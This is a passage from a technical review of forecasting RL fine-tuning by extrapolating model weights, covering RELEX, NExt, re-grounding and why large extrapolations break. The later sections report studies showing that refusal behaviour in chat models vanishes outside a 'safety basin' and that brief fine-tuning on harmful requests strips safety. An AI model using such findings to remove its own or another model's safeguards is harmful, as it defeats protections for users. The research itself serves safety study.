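Wei and colleagues turned their rank-1 finding into a forecasting method called RELEX. It computes each tensor's rank-1 direction, v, and coefficient, c(t), as in their analysis of full runs, but from only the checkpoints in an early window. It then fits a line, c(t) = at + b, by least squares and predicts the tensor's weights at step T as θ0 + (aT + b)v.

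Suppose that after steps 1, 2 and 3, two weights have moved (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) thousandths from their starting values. The first is drifting steadily, and the second has just jumped at random. A line from the start through the third checkpoint predicts (10, 3.3) at step 10. RELEX predicts about (10.4, 2.3), which reduces the effect of the jump but doesn't remove it.

The researchers compared the methods after 15% of a 500-step GRPO run for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a larger set of competition-style problems:

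| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full RLVR | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

RELEX's average score over MATH and five harder competition benchmarks was 1.6 points above full training's on the smallest model, 0.7 above on the middle one and 0.9 below on the largest. Logit extrapolation came last on MATH for every model, which fits poorly with the gains Wang and colleagues reported.

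Much of the improvement came from the real training, however. With a 75-step window, the forecast for step 100 already scored 67.8% on the smallest model and 79.6% on the middle one. Extrapolating to step 500 took almost no computation and added another 3.8 and 6.0 points, a minority of the total improvement.

The choice of window also favours RELEX slightly. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and their main comparison uses those that gave the highest MATH accuracy at step 500. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the other windows gave accuracies between 83.7% and 85.0%, just below full training.

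### What the choice of curve changes

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RELEX with a 75-step window reached 71.6% accuracy at step 500. Using the first five or ten directions instead of one lowered this to about 70.5%. Separately, fitting the raw weights instead of the rank-1 coefficient lowered it to 70.7%.

Replacing the straight line with a cubic curve failed badly, with accuracy falling from 66.9% at step 100 to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.1% at step 500. A cubic can always fit the window at least as well as a line, because a line is a special case of it, but a good fit there doesn't make the curve safe to extend. Step 500 is 6.7 times as far from the start as step 75, so a cubic term grows by a factor of about 300 (6.7³) between them. A term that accounts for only 1% of the movement within the window therefore adds about three times the whole of that movement by step 500.

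A small neural network did much better than the cubic. It was slightly worse than the line at step 200 (69.5% against 70.0%) and slightly better at step 500 (72.1% against 71.6%).

### Right accuracy, wrong weights

RELEX did not predict the weights themselves well. For the smallest model at step 500, the length ratio of 2.70 and the cosine of 0.35 given earlier mean that the prediction moved about 95% as far as the real update in the real update's direction. It also moved about 2.5 times the real update's length at right angles to it. (A random walk without drift would give about 86% for the first figure, so the 95% isn't strong evidence that RELEX found the true direction.)

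Like the large edits in the DARE experiments, the sideways movement hardly affected accuracy. RELEX therefore found a model that was as good as the trained one but had different weights. This is stronger evidence that the objective keeps improving along an early direction than that training follows a straight path.

### How far ahead the forecast holds

The usable horizon depends on both the model and the length of the observation window:

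| Model | Window | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 steps | 69.2% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| | 75 | 70.1% | 71.6% | 65.7% | 68.4% |
| | 100 | 69.5% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| | 125 | 69.9% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 82.4% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| | 75 | 82.8% | 85.6% | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| | 100 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
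| | 125 | 84.6% | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the longer windows gave stable forecasts out to step 1,000. The model of drift and random movement predicts this, since a longer window gives a better estimate of the drift.

The opposite happened with Qwen3-4B-Base, where the 125-step window was 27 points worse than the 50-step one at step 1,000. Wei and colleagues suggest that the main direction of training changes over time, and by different amounts in different models. A longer window would then mix early and later directions.

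The longer window may instead have found an equally good direction but moved the model along it faster, so that the forecast overshot sooner. This would also fit the table. With 100 steps, the forecast had reached 85.2% by step 300, while with 75 steps it took until step 500 to reach 85.6%. The best accuracy from each window varied only from 84.1% to 85.6%, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the longer window isn't worse in itself, and the engineer only needs to stop earlier.

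In Wei and colleagues' results, when RELEX observed 50 steps and extrapolated from them, accuracy was lower at step 1,000 than at step 500 for all three models, and it collapsed on Qwen3-8B-Base. Their abstract nevertheless says that accuracy continues to improve up to step 1,000 in this setup. They stopped the real runs at step 500, when accuracy had levelled off, so it is unknown what real training would have reached by step 1,000.

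### The case against a straight line

In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that the rank-1 part of an update need not evolve linearly. For RLVR runs on four models, they fitted lines to the rank-1 parts of the first ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. R² was below zero for more than half of the parameter updates, meaning that the line predicted the five values less accurately than their average would have.

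R² is a demanding test because it compares the line's predictions with the average of the later values, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. If a weight's next five values are 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05, and the line is 0.02 too high each time, the errors are only about 2%, but R² is −1.

The two groups reach different conclusions, but this result doesn't directly contradict the R² of 0.98 that Wei and colleagues reported. Chen and colleagues took the strongest pattern inside each update separately, as AlphaRL does, and that pattern can rotate from one checkpoint to the next. Wei and colleagues fixed a single direction for the whole run and measured the fit on the same steps they used to find that direction. When they extrapolated, their predicted weights also drifted far from the real ones.

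Chen and colleagues' alternative, NExt, trains a small neural network to make the forecast. They first run RLVR with LoRA for 150 steps, saving a checkpoint every ten. For each weight matrix, the network receives the rank-1 parts of two changes, one since the start of training and one since the previous checkpoint. It learns to predict the rank-1 part of the change over the next 50 steps. They then apply the network to the last checkpoint, multiply its prediction by 1.5, add the result to the weights, and train normally for another 100 steps.

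They chose LoRA because the strongest pattern made up a larger share of the update than in ordinary training. They measured this share by dividing the largest singular value by the sum of all singular values. This measure automatically favours LoRA, because their LoRA updates can contain at most 64 patterns, while an ordinary update can contain thousands, each adding to the sum.

The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for four Qwen2.5 models, using two benchmarks for the smaller pair and five for the larger:

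| Method | Real steps | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 250 | 18.9% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 26.3% |
| GRPO | 400 | 21.1% | 30.7% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| AlphaRL | 250 | 19.7% | 28.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| Linear extrapolation of all weights | 250 | 18.7% | 29.6% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| NExt | 250 | 21.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.3% |

NExt scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than 400 steps of ordinary GRPO while using 37.5% fewer steps. That margin is too small to show that its models are better, but the reduction in steps is substantial. The linear methods did no better overall than training for 250 steps.

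That advantage may not come from the nonlinear forecast, because NExt used LoRA while the linear methods extrapolated ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues ran NExt without LoRA, it scored 19.8% on the 1.5B model and 28.7% on the 3B model. The linear methods scored 18.7% to 19.7% and 28.4% to 29.6%, so the neural network had no clear advantage over them. No one has yet tested a linear forecast from the same LoRA checkpoints, so the benefit could come from LoRA.

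NExt also relies on its last 100 steps of training, which follow the extrapolation. They raised the 1.5B model's score from 18.8% to 21.6% and the 3B model's from 29.1% to 31.0%.

### Alternating real and extrapolated steps

Wang and colleagues return to real training repeatedly, a method they call periodic re-grounding. Each cycle has m real steps followed by n extrapolated ones. If a cycle starts at step τ, the update rule is:

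Real step: W(k+1) = W(k) − η∇L(W(k))

Extrapolated step: W(k+1) = W(k) + [W(τ+m) − W(τ)]/m

Here η is the learning rate and L is the RL loss. Each extrapolated step repeats the average movement of the cycle's real steps, so taking n of them is equivalent to extrapolating with α = n/m. The next cycle measures a new direction, starting from the extrapolated weights.

With 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps per cycle (α = 1), the model reached 40% on AIME24 after 900 real steps, a speed-up of 1.6 times over ordinary RL. With 20 real and 100 extrapolated steps (α = 5), it passed a lower target, 38%, after 180 real steps. Ordinary RL needed 1,100 steps to reach that target, so the speed-up was 6.1 times.

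These ratios are also sensitive to noise in the scores. Ordinary RL improved by only about 0.7 points per 100 steps between step 200 and step 1,100. If its measured accuracy were one point higher throughout, it would reach 38% about 140 steps sooner, and the speed-up would be about 5.3 times.

Comparing models after the same number of real steps avoids this problem:

| Real steps | AIME24, ordinary RL | AIME24, re-grounding | Four-benchmark average, ordinary RL | Four-benchmark average, re-grounding |
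|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.7% | 33.2% | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 33.9% | 36.7% | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| 800 | 34.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 38.3% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 46.8% |

Re-grounding scored higher on all three mathematics benchmarks at every budget. On LiveCodeBench it was about a point better at two budgets and about a point worse at the other two.

Raising the learning rate also makes training take larger steps, but accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues raised it tenfold. They attribute the drop to amplified noise in the gradients. Re-grounding also amplifies noise: in the model of drift and random movement, the 20-and-100 schedule and a sixfold higher learning rate both accumulate √6, or about 2.4, times as much random movement as ordinary training over the same distance. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why re-grounding works and the higher learning rate fails.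 A sixfold increase in the learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

### Which models, tasks and algorithms

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models learning mathematics with GRPO. Wei and colleagues tested only this setting. Chen and colleagues also used RLOO and REINFORCE++, where NExt again matched or beat 400 ordinary training steps, and found similar results on multiple-choice questions in other subjects, but only with Qwen2.5 models.

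Cai and colleagues applied AlphaRL after 40% of training and recovered roughly three-quarters or more of the gain from the remaining training on GLM-4-9B and Llama 3 8B. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base to play a simplified form of poker against itself. At 40% of training, it won 43% of its games against another language model. AlphaRL raised its win rate to 59%, compared with 65% after full training.

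None of these forecasts used a learned reward model, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether RLHF has the same linear dynamics. For DPO, the only evidence is about the rank-1 component that AlphaRL relies on. Cai and colleagues found that this component alone gave 62% of the fully trained model's accuracy on MATH500, compared with 100% for DAPO. However, it made up only about 11% of the DPO update's length, so their rescaling made it almost nine times as long. The low score may mean that DPO spreads its improvement over many components, or only that the rescaled component was too large.

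## How large updates break the approximation

Most of the extrapolated models in the previous sections got worse once α was large enough. Some lost a few points of accuracy, while others stopped writing readable text. At least five mechanisms can cause these failures. Reducing α helps with all of them, but other remedies, such as a better estimate of the direction, help with only some.

### Curvature overtakes the slope

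As α grows, curvature makes the score rise, peak and then fall gradually. Three or four scores near the trained model are usually enough to detect this pattern. Curvature limits single training steps in the same way. Suppose a weight differs from its best value by x, and the loss has curvature h in that direction. A gradient-descent step with learning rate η changes the difference to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is 0.5, the step halves the difference, and a step twice as long would reach the best value. If ηh is 1.8, the step overshoots, leaving a difference of −0.8x. A step 20% longer would leave a difference of −1.16x, putting the weight farther from its best value than where it started.

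A model's sharpness is the curvature of its loss in the most sharply curved direction. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes a known pattern in ordinary gradient descent, in which sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then fluctuates around that value. Each step in the sharpest direction then moves the weight from x to about −x, measured from the minimum, so a longer step would end farther from the minimum than it began. But the next step brings the weight back, so these movements mostly cancel over a whole run. An engineer may therefore be able to extend the complete update even when training couldn't have taken longer steps. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that large language models follow this pattern, since they train on random batches with optimisers that adapt to curvature.

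### The network's features change

A first-order approximation uses gradients from one point in weight space. Those gradients depend on the network's features (the patterns its layers respond to), which a large update can change.

Rofin and colleagues measured this in four models with one billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3). They fine-tuned each model with SFT on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. They found the main directions in the model's internal representations before and after training, and calculated the average angle between the two sets. The angle is zero if the directions stay the same and grows as they change.

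The researchers compared models at the same training loss, so that all had learned the new data equally well. Models trained with higher learning rates had larger angles and lower scores on six tests of general ability.

They traced the difference to what happens within a single step. In the first 100 steps of training OLMo 1, each further move along a step reduced the loss by less but rotated the features by nearly the same amount. Suppose that moving s times a step's length reduces the loss by s − 0.3s² and rotates the features by s degrees. The full step then reduces the loss by 0.7 and rotates the features by 1 degree. Doubling the step reduces the loss by only 0.8 but rotates the features by 2 degrees, which is 1.75 times as much rotation per unit of loss reduction.

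A network can score well on a new task whether or not its old features have survived. Rofin and colleagues showed this with a toy network of 100 features, where each feature's strength was the product of two weights. Pre-training had given the network some features that the new task needed and others that it didn't. Large and small training steps both fitted the new data almost perfectly, but large steps erased much more of the features that the new task didn't need.

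The usual sign of feature change is that a model still does well on the trained task while its other abilities decline, but this pattern can have other causes. Mathematics scores also fell when Zhu, Zhang and Wang extrapolated only the outputs and left the features alone. Measuring the angle helps to identify the cause. If other abilities decline while the angle hardly changes, the training objective itself may conflict with them.

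### Small changes multiply across layers

A network passes its input through many layers in sequence, so changes in different layers can compound. Suppose each of 30 layers initially multiplies its input by 1, and an update raises every factor by the same percentage:

| Increase per layer | Real output | First-order approximation | With the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
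| 2% | 1.81 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 5% | 4.32 | 2.50 | 3.59 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 4.00 | 8.35 |

If training raised each factor by 1%, the last row corresponds to α = 9. The first-order approximation gives less than a quarter of the real output, and even the second-order approximation gives less than half. When the changes are this large, terms of third order and above account for most of the first-order approximation's error.

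The accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of layers multiplied by the relative change in each. In a network with 30 layers, this product is 0.3 when each layer changes by 1%, and the approximation works well, but at 10% the product is 3 and the approximation fails. With 60 such layers, the product would reach 3 at changes of about 5% per layer.

This is close to a worst case, because all the changes push the output in the same direction. If 15 layers rise by 10% and the other 15 fall by 10%, the output is 0.86, compared with 1 under the first-order approximation.

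Real language models also have residual connections, which reduce the compounding because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Suppose each layer adds 10% of the running total, multiplying it by 1.10. Raising every layer's contribution by a tenth changes this factor to 1.11. Over 30 layers, the final total rises by 31%, compared with a first-order prediction of 27%. Without the residual connections, the same relative change in each layer multiplied the output by 17.4.

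Normalisation layers also help keep the first-order approximation accurate. They rescale the running total before the next layer uses it, so growth in the total doesn't make later contributions larger. If the total starts at 1 and each of 30 layers adds 1, it ends at 31. Raising every contribution by 10% gives 34, exactly as the approximation predicts.

Neither feature removes the problem completely. Normalisation corrects the size of a representation but not its direction, so a rotation in an early layer still affects every later one. Layers also contain their own products and exponentials. An attention layer, for example, multiplies two sets of numbers to score each earlier token, then weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score. Raising both sets of numbers by 10% raises a score by 21%. If one token leads another by 5 points, its lead grows to 6.05, and it gets 424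 times as much weight as the other token instead of 148 times.

Wang and colleagues measured the product of weight changes and input changes in one layer and found it negligible over ordinary RLVR training. But the ratio of this product to the linear terms grows in proportion to the length of the update. If the product were 0.5% of the linear change over the original update, it would be 5% over an update ten times as long.

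To detect compounding, an engineer can run the same text through the starting, trained and extrapolated models and record the running total after every layer. If the network is linear along the update, the extrapolated model's total differs from the starting model's by 1 + α times as much as the trained model's does. If changes are compounding, this prediction is accurate in the early layers and gets steadily worse in later ones.

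### Errors in the direction grow with α

An update contains useful and random movement, and extrapolation multiplies both by 1 + α. If the loss curves upwards in the random directions, the damage from random movement grows with the square of 1 + α. Random movement that lowers the trained model's accuracy by 0.1 points would lower it by 0.4 points at α = 1 and 10 points at α = 9.

We can estimate how much of an update is random by dividing the training run in half. Suppose each half has the same useful movement, of length d, and separate random movement, of length s. In a space with billions of dimensions, the random parts are almost perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between the two halves is about

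d² / (d² + s²)

If the cosine is 0.2, the random movement in each half is twice as long as the useful movement. A low cosine can also mean that the useful direction changed between the two halves. Comparing the same stage of two runs with different random seeds avoids this problem, but requires training twice.

When random movement is large, different estimates of the direction tend to give similar results for small α but very different results for large α. Wei and colleagues' forecasts for Qwen3-8B-Base show this pattern.

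### A collapse that nearby results did not predict

The table shows the MATH accuracy of the models RELEX predicted from each observation window. Before training, the model scored 73.9%.

| Target step | 50-step window | 75-step window | 100-step window | 125-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.6% | 83.7% | – | – |
| 200 | 84.9% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| 300 | 85.9% | 86.2% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
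| 400 | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| 500 | 84.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| 750 | 57.4% | 78.3% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 22.7% | 50.4% | 82.4% | 85.6% |

The four forecasts are within half a point of each other at step 400, but the best and worst are 63 points apart at step 1,000.

RELEX moves every tensor in a fixed direction at a constant rate, so all the models in one column lie on a straight line in weight space. For the 50-step window, α, measured from the end of the window, is about 1 at step 100, 9 at step 500 and 19 at step 1,000.

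To test whether curvature could explain the collapse, we fitted a parabola to the first five scores from the 50-step window. It peaks near step 320 and predicts 80% at step 750 and 72% at step 1,000, but the real scores were 57% and 23%. Five points can't determine a parabola very precisely, but both scores are below even the 95% prediction intervals, whose lower ends are about 68% and 41%. The model failed much more sharply than a second-order correction predicts, and by step 1,000 it was far worse than before training.

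Accuracy is an imperfect substitute for the training objective, partly because it can't go below 0% or above 100%. Fitting the parabola to the log-odds of a correct answer, which have no such limits, gives almost the same result, 80% at step 750 and 67% at step 1,000.

Accuracy can also collapse while the underlying probabilities change fairly smoothly, because a long solution needs many correct tokens in a row. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it. If the chance of such a mistake is 0.01% per token, the model succeeds 95% of the time. At 0.1% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 1% it succeeds less than 1% of the time. The objective may therefore have fallen more gradually than accuracy did, but the collapse still shows that good results up to step 500 don't guarantee acceptable ones at step 750.

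The success of the longer windows suggests that errors in the direction contributed. In the previous section's model of drift and random movement, the random movement in a forecast is proportional to the target step divided by the square root of the window length, so lengthening the window from 50 steps to 125 reduces it by 37%. But a longer window also shortens the predicted update, and may have helped partly by moving the weights less far. For Qwen3-4B-Base, longer windows made distant forecasts worse, so random movement can't be the whole explanation for every model.

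### The region where a model still works

A large enough change to the weights can make a model stop working altogether. Its answers may become gibberish, break the required format or run on until they reach the token limit. An engineer can detect this with little effort by counting answers that don't end properly. Several groups have tried to measure how far the weights can move before this happens.

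*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. The models were from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Mistral and Vicuna families, and each had 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers scaled the random change in each layer to the norm of that layer's weights. They then gave the changed models 80 harmful requests and checked the answers for common refusal phrases.

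Each model kept refusing within a certain distance of its original weights, a region Peng and colleagues called a safety basin. Beyond it, refusals disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing, so gibberish output doesn't explain the missing refusals. Changes more than half as long as the weight vector itself broke the models completely. General knowledge scores, by contrast, were highest at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction.

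Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed NExt, found basins for other abilities too in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Scores barely changed within a basin and collapsed outside it. Larger models had wider basins, and the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a smooth slope instead of a basin.

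The two groups disagree about general knowledge, perhaps because they scored it differently. Chen and colleagues found basins mainly when they marked a model's written answers right or wrong. When they used the probabilities the model assigned to answers, the scores changed smoothly.

Accuracy can form a basin with steep sides even when probabilities change smoothly. Suppose a model always picks the highest-scoring answer, the right answer leads by 4 points, and moving the weights reduces this lead by 1 point per unit of distance. The model stays correct up to a distance of 4 and is wrong beyond it. If most questions have similar leads, accuracy stays flat and then collapses, even though the scores change at a constant rate.

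Chen and colleagues argue that this is only part of the explanation. Within a basin, the model often wrote different sentences and still reached the right answer. The coding models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* also kept changing while their average score stayed flat. Models at neighbouring values of α shared more than 80% of their solved problems, but the overlap fell steadily to about 55% for the most distant pairs. Behaviour can therefore change a lot while the score stays flat, which makes the score a poor indicator of how close the model is to the edge of the basin. The probabilities of fixed answers change smoothly, so they are a better early warning.

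### Random directions and training directions

The width of a basin measured in random directions is weak evidence of its width along an update, so it is not a reliable limit on α. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, formally defines a safety basin as the set of points along two random directions where the rate of harmful answers stays below a threshold.

In a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a given update is typically about 0.00001. A random change a thousand times as long as the update therefore moves the weights along the update's direction by only about 1% of the update's length.

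Random directions also usually have little overlap with directions of sharp curvature. Suppose a model has a million directions, one with a curvature of 1,000 and the others with none. A random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0005 on average, while a step of the same length in the sharp direction raises it by 500.

Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions keep Qwen2.5-7B in its safety basin when the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. They then moved each model along the most harmful direction they could find, and every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

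Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The researchers took three fine-tuning updates of Qwen2.5-7B, scaled them up to the same length as the random changes, and moved the starting model's weights along each one. This closely resembles weight-space extrapolation, although the purpose was to measure damage.

- The update that turned the model into its official long-context version behaved much like a random direction.
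- An update from one pass over Alpaca, a set of general instructions, had a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- An update from ten steps of training on harmful requests destroyed the model's safety almost immediately, while its other abilities remained intact.

The width of the basin depends on the training data and on which ability we measure, so the same model can be well inside the basin for mathematics but already outside the one for safety.

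Peng and colleagues also followed fine-tuning directions. They trained LLaMA 2 on 100 harmful examples, after which it complied with 95.4% of harmful requests, up from 0.2%. On a map of the weights between the original and trained models, each pass over the data moved the model further from its starting point until it left the basin. Adding 100 safe examples to the training data kept the model in the basin.

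Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a smoothed model, whose score is the average over random noise of standard deviation σ in each weight. If the smoothed score before fine-tuning is p, the score after an update of length ‖Δθ‖ is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ )

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found p ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With these values, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 for an update of length 0.0038. Moving each of 7 billion weights by one millionth would give an update of length 0.084, about twenty times as long. The theorem is correct, but it covers much shorter updates than fine-tuning normally makes, and the researchers themselves call the guarantee loose.

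They had more success widening the basin. They pre-trained a small GPT-2 model while adding random noise to its weights at each step, so that it learned to predict text despite the noise. The model then tolerated larger random changes to its weights and lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca.

### Does longer pre-training make models more fragile?

The size of update a model can tolerate may also depend on how long it was pre-trained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same assistant conversations, choosing the learning rate that worked best on the new task.

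Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse than the other checkpoint at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its performance matched that of a checkpoint pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. This effect is called catastrophic overtraining.

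The effect wasn't found in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that a larger model needs more data to reach the same stage. At 3 trillion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter model on about 430.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differed in learning rate, because the rate falls gradually during pre-training. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. These models had 15 to 90 million weights and were trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text.

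The same noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. At first, the benefit of more pre-training outweighed the extra damage, but beyond some number of tokens the damage grew faster. With larger noise, this point came earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others.

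Their theory uses a simplified two-layer network that learns the strongest features of its data first. Noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other, so each feature the network learns increases the noise's effect. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ² but increases the damage from noise by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 reduces the loss by 4 and adds 1 of damage, a net improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 reduces the loss by only 0.09 and adds 0.15 of damage, so the noisy network would have been better without it.

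Rofin and colleagues instead argue that fragility increases because lowering the learning rate during pre-training makes the model sharper, and sharper models forget more during fine-tuning. If sharpness settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises sharpness from 2,000 to 20,000. An update of the same length in the sharpest direction could then do ten times as much damage. They cite several studies in which models moved into sharper regions as the learning rate fell. They also cite concurrent work by Watts and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pre-training.

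The two explanations may be compatible. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every controlled run, so this decay alone can't explain why longer runs were more fragile. But a longer run spends more steps at each low learning rate, which may give sharpness more time to rise. If the learning rate is the main cause, developers could avoid much of the fragility without using less data.

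Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their basins widened during pre-training, and they suggest that very long pre-training might make a model more robust to fine-tuning. The difference could come from how robustness was measured. Suppose longer pre-training increases the right answer's lead from 2 points to 6, but also makes that lead shrink by 2 points per unit of distance the weights move, instead of 1. The basin widens from 2 units to 3, even though the model's probabilities have become twice as sensitive to weight changes. The model would look more fragile when measured by perplexity, but more robust on a test that marks answers right or wrong.

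None of these studies of pre-training length extrapolated an alignment update, and Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. If their result carries over, a value of α that is safe for one checkpoint could be too large for a later checkpoint of the same model, even with an update of the same size.
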